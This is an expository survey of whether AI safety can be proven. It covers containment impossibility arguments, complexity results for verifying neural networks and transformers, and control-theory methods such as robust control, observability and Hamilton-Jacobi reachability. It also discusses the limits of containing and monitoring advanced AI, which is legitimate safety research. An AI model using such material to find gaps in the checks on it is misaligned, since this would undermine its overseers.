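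Yampolskiy cites the containment proof in his 2020 survey and notes that it holds "only for arbitrary programs". His own case also rests on the burden of proof. In *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), he observes that computer scientists normally check that a problem is solvable before they invest in solving it, and that he knows of no proof, or even rigorous argument, that people can control advanced AI. He borrows a distinction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, between two meanings of "impossible". It can mean that a mathematical proof from stated axioms rules something out, or only that the speaker can't see how to do it. Yampolskiy says that he is after the mathematical kind. Rice's theorem proves in that sense that a universal checker is impossible, but nobody has such a proof for checking a particular AGI that its designers built to be checked.

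Other papers also infer what a system will do from what it could compute. Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026), in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, claim to prove that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. But a spreadsheet with a programming language is expressive enough for some questions about its behaviour to be undecidable, and most spreadsheets only add up columns. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, argues from the same theorems that people should stop pursuing complete containment and put the money and computing power into detecting and correcting bad behaviour. That may be good advice, but it does not follow from undecidability alone, because undecidability still allows proofs about restricted systems.

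### Sound, complete and fast

A natural reply to these arguments is that real computers are finite. Turing's machine has endless memory, but a data centre has a fixed number of chips, so an analyst could in principle check every state. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, June 2026), a single-author preprint, tries to rebut this reply. Its main theorem about fixed systems is that no verifier can be sound, complete and fast for all highly expressive AGI systems, where "fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem.

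For systems with unlimited inputs, Gumbau Mezquita relies on Rice's theorem and Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic contains true statements it cannot prove. In any such system, therefore, some safe programs cannot be proved safe.

For finite systems, Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search decides whether one fixed system is safe, but raises two objections. First, the search may take far too long. Chess, for example, has some 10⁴⁴ positions, too many to examine. Second, a certificate that covers finite systems of every size is limited by Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 proof that no algorithm can list all the logical statements that are true in every finite structure. For any program, a logician can write a sentence describing a complete run as a table, with one row for each moment and one column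 for each memory cell. A finite table that fits the sentence exists exactly when the program halts, so deciding whether one exists would solve the halting problem, even though each table is finite.

Soundness, completeness and speed do conflict, and over-approximation handles this by giving up completeness, which lets it be both sound and fast. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that practical methods work by giving something up, but disagrees with engineers about whether what remains is enough.

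Trakhtenbrot's theorem also covers more than an engineer usually needs, since an engineer wants to certify one system on hardware of known size. Gumbau Mezquita replies that an AGI may rewrite itself into any finite configuration, and has a separate theorem about guarantees that must survive such changes. But a system that rewrites itself within one data centre is still limited by that data centre's memory.

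Gumbau Mezquita shows that checking a specification is, in the worst case, *PSPACE-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Gumbau Mezquita adds that, if such problems have no polynomial-time solution in general, some specifications have no verification procedure faster than exponential. This overstates the result, because some growth rates lie between polynomial and exponential. PSPACE-hardness also describes how the time needed in the worst case grows as problems get larger, so it gives an analyst little information about a particular system. Gumbau Mezquita says explicitly that not every specification is intractable.

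The argument also depends heavily on how AGI is defined. Gumbau Mezquita defines it as a system that can express every computable function and modify itself without limit, and narrow AI as a system that works within a decidable logic. One such logic is the arithmetic of real numbers with addition, multiplication and comparison, for which Alfred Tarski found a decision procedure. A network that passes its input once through a fixed number of layers, using only these operations, would count as narrow by this definition even if it outperformed people at most intellectual work.

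### Machines that always halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, accept that no algorithm can judge the alignment of an arbitrary model. They propose building AI from a finite set of operations, each proven to be aligned, so that the guarantee is part of the architecture from the start. They also want a halting constraint, which guarantees that the system reaches a final state after finitely many steps.

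Gumbau Mezquita answers that certifying all finite configurations remains impossible even under the restriction. Each fixed machine that is certain to halt on a finite domain becomes decidable, though deciding it may take an enormous amount of computation.

Halting alone would not make safety decidable, even without Trakhtenbrot's theorem. For any program P, we can write another that accepts a number n, runs P for n steps, and prints a customer's address if P has halted by then and "ok" otherwise. This second program always halts, but it prints the address for some n if and only if P halts, so no algorithm can decide the safety of all programs of this form. The analyst also needs a limit on n, such as 1,000, so that she can try every number from 0 up to the limit.

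Gumbau Mezquita's answer mostly does not apply to the other half of the proposal, which is to build only from proven operations. A designer who does this must prove that every permitted way of combining the operations preserves the property. Rice's theorem does not rule that out, because she never has to classify an arbitrary program. The proof may still be difficult, because separate proofs for the parts would miss a failure like that of the two purchasing agents with a shared account. No one has shown how to build an AGI from such operations, and developers today get their most capable models by training them instead.

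### A trusted system that must stay silent

In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) use a similar argument to prove that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at once, as they define these terms. A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim, though it may answer "don't know". It is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe. It is an *AGI* if it has a nonzero chance of solving any problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

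In the simplest case, a system A takes programs as input and outputs whether they always halt. Panigrahy and Sharan construct a program G that runs A on G's own code. If A answers that G halts, G enters an endless loop. If A gives any other answer, G halts at once. The answer "G halts" would therefore be false, so a safe A never gives it, and G halts. Anyone who trusts A can use this reasoning to prove that G halts, but A can never give that answer. This case assumes that A always finishes and uses no randomness, and the full proof removes both assumptions.

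The result depends heavily on the definitions. "Safe" here means truthful, so a system that empties a bank account without making any false claim would count as safe, and so would one that answers "don't know" to everything. This is close to what logicians call soundness, and the theorem is roughly that a sound verifier is incomplete in at least one case that people can solve. The definition of "AGI" is strict, because failing on G alone disqualifies a system. People don't meet that standard either. If a program halts exactly when Alice does not predict that it will, her colleague Bob can correctly predict that it halts, but Alice can't. A second AI system could likewise easily give the right answer about G.

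The argument depends on trust more than it seems to, because the human proof uses A's safety as a premise. Without trust in A, the person has no proof that G halts, so A's failure to answer does not count against A. Panigrahy and Sharan say that looser definitions might allow a system to be safe, trusted and generally capable at once. They also find a similar limit for systems that give probabilities, where programs given a probability p of halting must halt about that often.

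They also prove the theorem for planning, which is a reachability question too, since the system must find moves that lead from a start to a goal or prove that none exist. A developer who relied on a trusted AI system to check other systems would have to accept that it sometimes abstains, which over-approximation already requires.

### Undecidability in dynamical systems

These paradoxes extend beyond computer science into control engineering, as Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in the 1990s. They proved that a *recurrent network*, whose outputs feed back into it at the next step, can simulate any Turing machine. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and limits the result to the range from 0 to 1. In 1995 they described a single network of 886 units that can run any program.

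The network stores an unlimited memory in one number. The memory is a stack of zeros and ones, of which the machine can read only the top one. The network encodes the stack as a base-4 fraction, with the digit 1 for each zero and 3 for each one. A stack with 1 on top and 0 below becomes 3/4 + 1/16 = 13/16. To read the top symbol, the network computes 4 × 13/16 − 2 = 1.25 and cuts it off at 1, the correct value. To remove that symbol, it computes 4 × 13/16 − 3 = 1/4, which represents a stack holding just a 0. Reading this stack gives 4 × 1/4 − 2 = −1, which the network cuts off at 0. Putting the 1 back gives 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/4 = 13/16 again.

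Neural networks routinely compute sums like these, and together with two stacks and a small control program, they make a full computer. If a Turing machine halts, some unit of the network that simulates it switches to 1. Because the halting problem is undecidable, no algorithm can decide for every such network whether a given unit ever reaches 1.

The proof needs numbers of unlimited precision, because each stored symbol takes up two binary digits. A 32-bit fraction holds only 16 symbols. On real hardware, the 886-unit network becomes a finite system with at most 2^(886 × 32) states, or about 10⁸⁵³⁵. Reachability is then decidable in principle, though exhaustive search is as infeasible as it is over a language model's possible contexts.

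In 1995, Thomas Henzinger and colleagues showed more precisely when reachability is decidable for *hybrid automata*. These models combine continuous change with switches between modes, such as a heater that turns on and off while the temperature drifts. Reachability is decidable under narrow conditions. In each mode every variable must change at a rate within fixed limits, every test must compare a single variable with a constant, and a switch that changes a variable's rate limits must also reset that variable. Without the reset requirement, or if tests can compare two variables, reachability becomes undecidable.

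An ordinary thermostat can fall outside the decidable class. Suppose it turns the heater off somewhere between 21 and 22 degrees and on again somewhere between 18 and 19. When the heater switches, the temperature starts to rise or fall from its current value instead of jumping to a new one, which breaks the reset condition. Yet the safety proof takes one line, because the heater is always off by the time the room reaches 22 degrees and always on by the time it cools to 18, so a temperature that starts in this range stays in it. Undecidability means that any given algorithm will fail on some systems in the class, but others, like this thermostat, can still be proved safe.

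### Networks of fixed size

The halting problem does not arise for a network that passes its input through a fixed number of layers and stops. Theoretical work on such networks usually uses *ReLU* units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The reachability question is whether some allowed input leads to a given set of outputs, such as the unsafe ones. For ReLU networks this question is decidable, but answering it can take too long to be practical.

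In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues argued that the reachability problem for neural networks is NP-complete, which would mean that every known exact method takes exponential time in the worst case. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found gaps in their proof and repaired them. For example, Katz and colleagues had used a small circuit to force each input to be nearly 0 or nearly 1, but the circuit also allowed other values. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem stays NP-complete for networks with only one hidden layer and one output.

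The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. The puzzles, known as 3SAT, consist of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false. For each variable, two ReLU units compute the input's distance from 1/2, which reaches its maximum of 1/2 only when the input is exactly 0 or 1. For each clause, one more unit computes a penalty. For "A or B or not C", the penalty is max(0, 1 − A − B − (1 − C)), which simplifies to max(0, C − A − B). When the inputs are all 0 or 1, this penalty is 1 if the clause fails, which happens only when A and B are false and C is true, and 0 otherwise.

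The network's output is the sum of the distances minus the penalties. With the three variables and one clause of the example, the output can be at most 1.5. A = 1, B = 0, C = 1 gives 1.5 − 0 = 1.5, while A = 0, B = 0, C = 1 gives 1.5 − 1 = 0.5. An undecided input such as A = 0.5 adds no distance, so the output can't exceed 1. The network can reach 1.5 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with 100 variables and 400 clauses needs only 600 units, but a fast method that worked for every such network would also solve every such puzzle quickly.

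Sälzer and Lange also traced the difficulty to the ReLU units, each of which is either active or outputs 0. Once the analyst fixes which units are active, the network becomes linear and standard methods solve the problem quickly. But with k units there are up to 2ᵏ patterns to try, or about 10¹⁸⁰ for 600 units. If the number of units stays below a fixed limit, the solving time grows only polynomially with the size of the rest of the problem. Sälzer and Lange think it unlikely that anyone will find other useful classes of network for which the problem is always easy.

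The result also weakens the reply that any particular system may still have its own proof of safety. An unsafe network can always be shown to be unsafe with short evidence, a pattern of active units that leads to an unsafe output, but proving a network safe may require excluding every such pattern. Most complexity theorists believe that no proof system gives every safe network a proof of polynomial length. Some networks may therefore be provably safe only through proofs too long to store on any computer.

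The worst case does not show how often this happens in practice. Logicians designed the hard networks to encode puzzles, and none of them came from training. Programs that solve such puzzles regularly handle formulas from chip design with over a million variables, even though the general problem is NP-complete. Trained networks might be similarly manageable or much harder, and finding out requires experience with actual verifiers.

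### Transformers

Similar questions are even harder for transformers, because their inputs vary in length. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies *encoders*, transformers that read a whole text and accept or reject it, as a spam filter does. The paper examines whether a given encoder accepts at least one text. Many safety questions take this form. To check that a filter accepts only files in which every key is followed by a valid value, an analyst asks whether it accepts at least one file that breaks the rule.

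In an idealised model, with texts of any length and numbers as precise as the calculation requires, it is undecidable whether an encoder accepts any text at all. The proof uses tiling puzzles, in which tiles must match their neighbours. A text lists the tiles row by row, with one tile in the first row, two in the second and so on. Attention lets the encoder compare each tile with the next one in its row and with the one in the same column of the next row, so it can accept exactly the texts that describe a correct tiling. Deciding whether it accepts any text would therefore decide whether a correct tiling exists, which no algorithm can do for every set of tiles. The result still holds when the precision of the numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length.

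The question becomes decidable if the analyst limits the length of the text, though it is still hard in the worst case. It also becomes decidable for texts of any length if the encoder stores every number in a fixed number of bits, as real computers do. With so few distinct values, an encoder can't keep track of everything in a very long text. Sälzer and colleagues show that if an encoder's markers of word position repeat at regular intervals, an analyst can cut stretches out of any sufficiently long accepted text and the encoder will still accept it. If such an encoder accepts any text, it therefore accepts one of at most exponential length, so the analyst only has to search up to that length.

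The computation may take a very long time to finish. For encoders with fixed-width numbers and arbitrary position markers, Sälzer and colleagues prove that the question is *NEXPTIME-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Mathematicians have proved that no method for a NEXPTIME-hard problem is fast in every case, whereas a fast method for NP-complete problems might still be found.

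The hardness proofs use attention that gives all its weight to the highest-scoring tokens. Deployed models spread attention more smoothly, and Sälzer and colleagues leave open whether the results hold for them. The results also apply only to methods that are both sound and complete. Existing tools for verifying transformers are incomplete, and Sälzer and colleagues note that the bounds do not extend to them without further argument.

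Chatbots also generate text, and idealised transformers that do so can simulate any Turing machine if they have unlimited working space. A deployed chatbot has only finitely many possible contexts, so every reachability question about it is decidable in principle, though there are far too many contexts to search. An agent that can save files has far more working space, and one that can rent extra storage whenever it runs short comes close to a Turing machine, whose tape is endless. Its operators can keep it finite by capping the storage, but the search would still be infeasible.

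## The view that control theory is built for uncertain and complex systems

Control engineers rarely have an exact model of a machine or search every state it can be in. An airliner gets lighter as it burns fuel, and its autopilot has to cope with unpredictable gusts. Perrier bases his case for formal control theory in AI on methods built for such conditions. He first considers the objections already described, that AI systems are too complex to model formally and that even a sound method may need too much computation to be practical. He replies that control theory is not limited to fully specified systems. Several of its branches exist because engineers so often lack a full specification.

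This reply is stronger than it may look because testing also relies on a model, even if it is only the unstated assumption that future use will resemble the test prompts. A control engineer has to state the model and how wrong it may be. For instance, Perrier says that a guarantee about a language model's outputs must cover both random sampling and the error that noisy training has left in the weights. He suggests that high-probability bounds may be more practical for such systems than absolute guarantees.

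He also doesn't expect anyone to model the whole system at once. In his stack of ten layers, each layer has its own controller and gives the layer above a bound, such as a limit on how strongly outputs respond to inputs, an envelope around the reachable set, or a probability. For example, if the operating system guarantees that an agent's program has no network connection, whoever analyses the agent can rely on this without knowing how the operating system enforces it.

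All of this requires models that are simple enough to compute with and accurate enough to trust. Perrier argues for a programme, but he lists its hardest step, building such models of AI agents, among the tasks for future research.

### What robust, stochastic and predictive control guarantee

*Robust control* replaces the exact model with a range of models and gives a guarantee that covers all of them. Suppose that at each step a quantity x is multiplied by a factor a, known only to be between 1 and 1.4, and that a disturbance then adds or subtracts up to 0.5. Without control, x can grow without limit. The engineer measures x and subtracts 1.2 times its value, which leaves (a − 1.2)x plus the disturbance. Since a − 1.2 is between −0.2 and 0.2, if the size of x is at most 0.625, its size at the next step is at most 0.2 × 0.625 + 0.5 = 0.625. The range from −0.625 to 0.625 is therefore an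 invariant set for any a between 1 and 1.4, even if a changes at every step.

The guarantee fails if the true system is outside the assumed range. If a is really 2.3, the correction leaves a factor of 1.1 and x can grow without limit. A wider range is safer to assume but harder to control. If a could be anything from 1 to 4, the best fixed multiple to subtract would be 2.5, which still leaves a factor of up to 1.5, so no correction of this kind would work across the whole range. Perrier is right that an approximate model can give a useful bound, but only if its errors have a known limit that is small enough. Finding that limit is most of the work in getting such a bound for a language model.

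In *stochastic control*, the engineer assumes a probability distribution for the disturbance instead of a fixed limit. This is usually the bell-shaped Gaussian distribution, under which very large disturbances are rare but possible, so no bounded region is certain to contain x forever. The guarantee is then about an average, or the probability of staying safe for a stated time. Even a system with a one-in-a-million chance of failing at each step has a 63% chance of failing within a million steps. The distribution also describes an attacker poorly, because an attacker picks the worst input on purpose. Perrier uses game theory for attackers, with the controller minimising a cost that an opponent tries to maximise. He uses similar equations for two AI systems that affect each other, and concedes that solving them may be very difficult.

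He cites *model predictive control* in response to the objection that control theory needs too much computation. At each step, the controller uses a model to predict a short stretch of the future, finds the best sequence of inputs that satisfies the constraints, and applies only the first input. It then measures the state and plans again. The short horizon saves computation but doesn't make the system safe. A car that travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop. If its controller plans only one second ahead, it considers only the next 20 metres and will start braking for a wall too late to stop.

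Engineers can solve this by requiring every plan to end in a state that is safe indefinitely. For the car, that means planning at least four seconds ahead and ending at rest. After the first step, the controller can follow the rest of the old plan if it can't find a better one, so it always has a safe option. The proof assumes that the model predicts the car's motion correctly, or within a known margin of error that the plan allows for. It also assumes that a safe resting state exists. An AI agent halfway through moving a company's database may not have one, because stopping could leave half of the records in each place.

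### Perrier's toy example

Perrier's worked example is the toy model of training described earlier, w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise, with a safety score y = c·w + noise, where c is a known list of how much each weight contributes to the score. The controller's goal is to keep the score near a target and the weights near preferred values, without large updates. It measures only the score, so it bases its updates on an estimate of the weights from a *Kalman filter*, which corrects the estimate after each measurement. Perrier cites the *separation principle*, a theorem that the best estimator combined with the best controller gives the lowest possible expected cost for linear systems with Gaussian noise and quadratic costs.

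The model is controllable by assumption, because every weight has its own update. The weak point is *observability*, which means that an observer can work out the state from the outputs over time. Kalman's test for observability mirrors the one for controllability. The analyst stacks the rows c, cA, cA² and so on into a matrix, and the system is observable if the matrix's rank equals the number of state variables. In this model, A is the identity matrix, because each weight stays the same apart from updates and noise. Every row therefore equals c, and the rank is 1 however many weights there are.

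With two weights and a score of w₁ + w₂, the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) both score 4, and so does (1000, −996). More measurements of the score don't help, because it doesn't depend on the difference w₁ − w₂. The controller can change that difference but can't tell which way it should. Meanwhile, noise adds to the error in the difference as a random walk. If each weight receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 per step, the error has a standard deviation of about 1.4 after 10,000 steps and keeps growing. If the score is the sum of n weights, the same thing happens in n − 1 directions.

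Perrier's formula for the filter also assumes that the uncertainty settles at a steady level, where each measurement removes as much uncertainty as the noise adds. A single score can remove uncertainty in only one direction per step. If there is more than one weight and the noise affects each independently, no steady level exists and the equation has no solution. The separation principle still holds over any fixed number of steps, but the lowest possible cost per step keeps rising if the cost counts every weight.

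This drift is harmless if the score measures everything that matters. Cowan, Chastain and colleagues (2011) give the general rule in *Nodal dynamics, not degree distributions, determine the structural controllability of complex networks*: unobservable states don't affect how outputs respond to inputs, and a controller that relies on those outputs cannot influence those states. If w₁ − w₂ determined whether the model disclosed customers' addresses, it could drift until the model was unsafe while the toxicity score stayed on target. A real network is also nonlinear, so drift in the other weights could change how the score depends on w, and c would no longer be correct.

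One easy repair is to add independent scores, each of which raises the rank by one, although a thousand scores for a billion weights would still leave 999,999,000 directions unobserved. Another is to train with *weight decay*, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. If the weights shrank by 1% per step, old errors would fade and the error in the example would level off at a standard deviation of about 0.1, with no extra measurements.

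The most effective fix is to read the weights, since developers have them in a file and don't need a filter to estimate them. As noted earlier, developers don't know how the weights relate to behaviour, but in the example this relationship is assumed to be known.

These faults are in the example, which Perrier calls a toy model, and do not affect most of his position. He argues that control theory can show which quantities a safety scheme must measure and act on, and in the example a standard test revealed a gap with one line of algebra. But the example gives no evidence that the method works for a real model.

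### Driver nodes in complex networks

Perrier also appeals to network control theory, which he says can help people understand and steer emergent behaviour. Liu, Slotine and Barabási (2011) started much of this work with *Controllability of complex networks*, which asked how many nodes someone must control directly to have full control of a network. They represented each node's state as a single number and assumed linear dynamics, with links carrying influence from node to node. The nodes that need their own independent input are called *driver nodes*.

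Kalman's test requires knowing the strength of every link, but Liu and Barabási note that these strengths are often unknown. Trying every possible set of driver nodes would also take 2^N − 1 tests for a network of N nodes. Liu, Slotine and Barabási avoided both problems by using only the map of which nodes influence which. Engineers call a network *structurally controllable* if it passes Kalman's test for at least one choice of link strengths, and such a network passes for almost all choices.

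The number of driver nodes follows from a *maximum matching*, the largest set of links in which no two share a starting node or an end node. A node is matched if one of these links points to it, and every unmatched node needs its own input. In the chain 1 → 2 → 3 → 4, all three links belong to the matching and only node 1 is unmatched, so one input controls the whole chain. In a star, where a hub points to three other nodes, all the links start at the hub, so the matching can contain only one. This leaves the hub and two outer nodes unmatched, so the star has three driver nodes. Like the heater that warms both ends of a room equally, an input to the hub moves the outer nodes in fixed proportions and cannot control them independently.

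A computer can find a maximum matching quickly, even for a network with hundreds of thousands of nodes. In the networks that regulate genes in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, between 75% and 97% of nodes had to be driver nodes. The figure was 32.5% for the Texas power grid, 16.5% for the 297 neurons of the worm *C. elegans*, and 4.5% for a network of trust among users of the website Slashdot. Driver nodes tended not to be the nodes with the most links. Sparse networks whose nodes varied widely in their number of links needed the most driver nodes, while dense networks whose nodes had similar numbers of links needed the fewest.

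Cowan and colleagues accept the mathematics but show that these numbers depend on an assumption about what a node does when nothing influences it. Liu and colleagues had assumed by default that such a node keeps its value forever. Most real nodes return to rest, as when proteins break down or neurons go quiet. The mathematics represents this tendency as a link from the node to itself. When every node has one, these self-links form a maximum matching that leaves no node unmatched, so a single input is enough to control any such network.

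For example, suppose two nodes follow x₁′ = −x₁ + u and x₂′ = −2x₂ + u. Both receive the same input, but the second returns to rest twice as fast. Then B is (1, 1) and AB is (−1, −2). These columns are independent, so the rank is 2 and the system is controllable. If the second node returned to rest at the same rate as the first, AB would be (−1, −1), the rank would be 1, and the system would not be controllable. Similarly, one heater could control the temperatures at both ends of the room if the ends lost heat at different rates.

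Cowan and colleagues call the conclusion that a power grid could be controlled through one input mathematically true but neither reasonable nor practical, and take it as a reason to doubt structural controllability as a guide to real networks. *Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) adds that the single input in this argument is connected to every node, so using one input can still require wiring the entire network. An operator with one input can also hold only one quantity at a chosen value, even if that input can bring the system briefly to any state. For safety, keeping the system within limits usually matters more than being able to reach any state briefly.

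### Networks that pass the test but resist steering

Networks that pass Kalman's test can be hard to steer for reasons besides the energy required. Sun and Motter (2013), in *Controllability transition and nonlocality in network control*, simulated random linear networks that were controllable in theory through a single node. They used ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 digits, to calculate the least-energy input that should take each network to a target. A run counted as a success if it ended within a millionth of the target. With few driver nodes, every run failed. The success rate rose abruptly to almost 100% once around 20% of the nodes were drivers, and the rise was sharper in larger networks.

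The cause lies in the *controllability Gramian*, a matrix that describes how far a given amount of input energy can move the state in each direction. In a large network with few inputs, the state barely moves in some directions, so even tiny rounding errors ruin the calculation. Calculating with more digits helps little, because the required precision grows exponentially as the number of driver nodes falls.

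Sun and Motter also found that the path to a nearby target can be very long. When 15% of the nodes were driver nodes, the average path to a target 0.01 units away was about 100,000 units long. The earlier cart example shows why a detour is necessary. If the cart is moving forward at velocity 3 and has to reach a point one centimetre behind it at the same velocity, it must stop, reverse past the point and accelerate again. A path between two safe states may therefore pass through unsafe ones. Long paths also leave the region where a linear approximation is accurate, which helps explain why plans based on linear approximations fail in nonlinear systems.

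This is a problem for operators who want precise control, but it can help a safety analyst. For a linear system that starts at zero, the Gramian gives the exact set of states that inputs of limited energy can reach in a given time. If the unsafe states are outside this set and nobody, including an attacker, can supply more energy, the system is safe for that time even though it passes Kalman's test. The failed runs alone don't prove that the system is safe, because an attacker doesn't need to hit a target to within a millionth.

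The best support for Perrier on the question of size is *Prevalence and scalable control of localized networks*, by Duan, Nishikawa and Motter (2022). They call a network *localized* if each node interacts strongly with only a small group of others. In such networks, the best response to a disturbance stays mostly in its neighbourhood, so a controller can be computed piece by piece. Their controllers performed close to the best possible with orders of magnitude less computation. They worked on nonlinear models of the power grid of the eastern United States, of an epidemic spread by air travel and of Alzheimer's disease in the brain. A significant fraction of the nodes still needed direct control.

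Almost all the real networks that Duan and colleagues examined were localized. Language models may not be, because attention lets every token draw on every earlier one. When Jaca and colleagues restricted attention to a moderate number of recent tokens, small changes to the prompt stopped spreading. This suggests designers could build in some locality, though this might make the models less capable.

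### Nonlinear networks and smaller goals

Müller and Schuppert (2011), in *Few inputs can reprogram biological networks*, soon questioned the high figures for gene networks. They pointed out that experimenters had turned one type of cell into another by activating one to five genes out of about 30,000, although the theory seemed to require control of 80%. Liu, Slotine and Barabási replied that full control means reaching every possible state, including combinations of gene activity that no living cell shows, while reprogramming only moves a cell from one stable pattern, or *attractor*, to another. In a star network, one input to the hub is enough if differences between the outer nodes don't matter. They added that maps of gene networks were very incomplete, and that ten times as many known links would reduce the 80% to about 11%.

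Zañudo, Yang and Albert (2016), in *Structure-based control of complex networks with nonlinear dynamics*, defined this smaller goal precisely. Their method controls the nodes that receive no links and enough other nodes to interrupt every feedback loop, forcing them all to behave as they would in the desired attractor. The rest of the network then follows. The proof covers a broad class of nonlinear dynamics in which each variable tends to decay, and it doesn't require knowing the equations. The method required controlling only 1% to 18% of the nodes in gene networks. In some social networks, it required controlling more nodes than structural controllability had suggested, so a smaller goal doesn't always make control easier.

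Linear theory can also pick the wrong nodes. Jiang and Lai (2019), in *Irrelevance of linear controllability to nonlinear dynamical networks*, simulated communities of plants and pollinators after a collapse and measured how well protecting a single pollinator species restored the others. Well-connected species usually helped most, but linear theory favoured poorly connected ones, and the two rankings were negatively correlated in most of the 43 communities. In a yeast gene network, several genes had no power to restore the system, yet linear theory gave each a high probability, in some cases over 80%, of belonging to a smallest set of driver nodes. An engineer who used a linear approximation to choose which parts of an AI system to monitor could make the same mistake.

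In *Tempological Control of Network Dynamics*, Zhang and Cornelius (2025) steered networks of oscillators by switching the connections between them. In one example, three oscillators could be connected in two ways, neither of which let them settle into synchrony. Switching between the two at the right moments synchronized them and kept them synchronized. With enough arrangements, the method succeeded in nearly every simulation. If synchrony were the unsafe state, an analyst who checked each arrangement separately would have declared both safe, even though switching could make the system unsafe. An AI service that switches between models or sets of tools could have the same problem, so the analysis has to cover the switching too.

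Nonlinear networks still lack a general theory. Zhang and Cornelius write that analytical results are much harder to establish for them than for linear networks. *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) describes choosing which output to measure and where to apply the input as critical, particularly when individual nodes are chaotic. In *Chaotic Dependence and Degree-Structure Mechanisms in Optimal Pinning Control of Complex Networks* (2025), Liu, Fan and colleagues call the search for a smallest set of driver nodes computationally intractable, and find that a tiny change in the control budget can abruptly change which nodes are best.

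Perrier's appeal to network control is therefore partly justified. Engineers can steer some very large nonlinear networks if they know the dynamics well or only need to move the network between a few attractors. A language model has one advantage over a cell, since its developers know every connection and its exact strength. But they don't have a list of its attractors or know which ones are safe. Also, most of this research is about steering a system rather than proving that it stays out of unsafe states.

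### Where the positions part

Both sides accept that some systems can be proven safe and that no method can do this for every system. They disagree about whether these methods can scale to AGI, whether an abstract model can represent AGI accurately enough, how much verifying one component shows about the whole system, and whether a proof still holds after the system changes.

Sceptics expect the computation to become unmanageable long before it covers a system as large as AGI. The worst-case theorems allow for this, but Perrier's side expects to find structure that keeps the computation manageable, like the locality of power grids.

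The dispute over abstraction is whether a simplified model can keep everything that safety depends on. Attractors describe a cell well enough for someone who wants to reprogram it, but a single safety score in the toy example misses almost every way the weights can drift.

Even if nobody can analyse the AGI itself, engineers might still be able to verify a small component around it, such as a filter that blocks dangerous actions. The sides disagree about how much harm such a component can prevent when the AGI is unverified and may be more capable than its designers.

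It matters whether a safety guarantee still holds as things change, because AGI would probably keep learning and would alter the world it acts in. Adaptive control, which adjusts a controller as the system changes, gives Perrier and those who share this view some reason to think a guarantee can hold. Sceptics reply that these methods handle only the kinds of change that someone has described in advance.

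## How far the computation of reachable sets scales

Whether reachability analysis could ever cover a system as large as AGI is partly an empirical question, and researchers keep publishing tests on larger systems. The size of system a tool can handle depends on what it computes. Grid methods that find every safe state of a physical machine become impractical beyond about five state variables. Tools that follow a set of inputs through a neural network have handled a network with 138 million parameters, though each analysis covered only changes to a single image.

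### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is a form of backward analysis that finds the states from which a system can no longer avoid danger. It starts from a function l(x) that is positive at safe states and zero or negative at unsafe ones, such as the distance to an obstacle. The *value function* V(x) is the lowest l that the system will pass through from state x if the controller acts as well as possible:

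V(x) = max over controls of (min over time of l).

If disturbances can push the system, the definition assumes the worst ones. The controller can keep the system safe if and only if V(x) is positive.

If the earlier car, which can brake at 5 metres per second squared, is d metres from a wall, then l = d. At speed v the car needs v²/10 metres to stop, so V = d − v²/10. At 20 metres per second and 50 metres from the wall, V is 10 and the car can stop in time. At the same speed and 30 metres from the wall, V is −10, so the car can no longer avoid the crash, even though it has not hit the wall yet.

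A controller can also use the value function to choose its action. Under full braking, V changes at the rate −v + (v/5) × 5 = 0, so the safety margin stays constant. If the car brakes at only 3 metres per second squared, the rate is −v + (v/5) × 3 = −0.4v, and the margin shrinks. The Hamilton-Jacobi equation generalises this by requiring that, at every state, either V equals l, because the current moment is the worst one, or the best available control keeps V constant. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) describes the resulting safety controller, which steers the system towards states of higher value.

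Few systems have a formula for V as simple as the car's, so engineers usually solve the equation on a grid of states. With 100 points per dimension, the car's two state variables need 10,000 cells. Six variables need 10¹² cells, or 4 terabytes at four bytes per cell, and ten need 10²⁰ cells, or 400 million terabytes. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* puts the practical limit at about five dimensions. GPT-3 represents each token internally with 12,288 numbers, and a grid over those would have 10²⁴⁵⁷⁶ cells.

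Some methods avoid the grid by assuming convexity or dynamics that preserve the order of states, which the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls strong assumptions. Others, such as *DeepReach* (2020), train a neural network to approximate V. Training needs no known solutions. The program picks states and times, measures how badly the network's output violates the Hamilton-Jacobi equation there, and adjusts the weights to reduce the violation. Training starts at the final moment, where V equals l, and gradually works backwards in time. The memory needed then depends on how complicated V is, not on the number of grid cells. *Enhancing the Performance of DeepReach on High-Dimensional Systems through Optimizing Activation Functions* (Wang and Wu, 2023) applies the method to a nine-dimensional problem of avoiding collisions between several vehicles.

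A learned value does not guarantee that a state is safe. Suppose the learned value for the car can be wrong by 2 metres. A state with a true value of −1 may then get a learned value of +1, and the analyst would declare it safe although a crash is inevitable. If she could prove that the error never exceeds 2 metres, she could restore the guarantee by accepting only states with a learned value above 2. Low error at the sampled states does not prove that the bound holds at every state.

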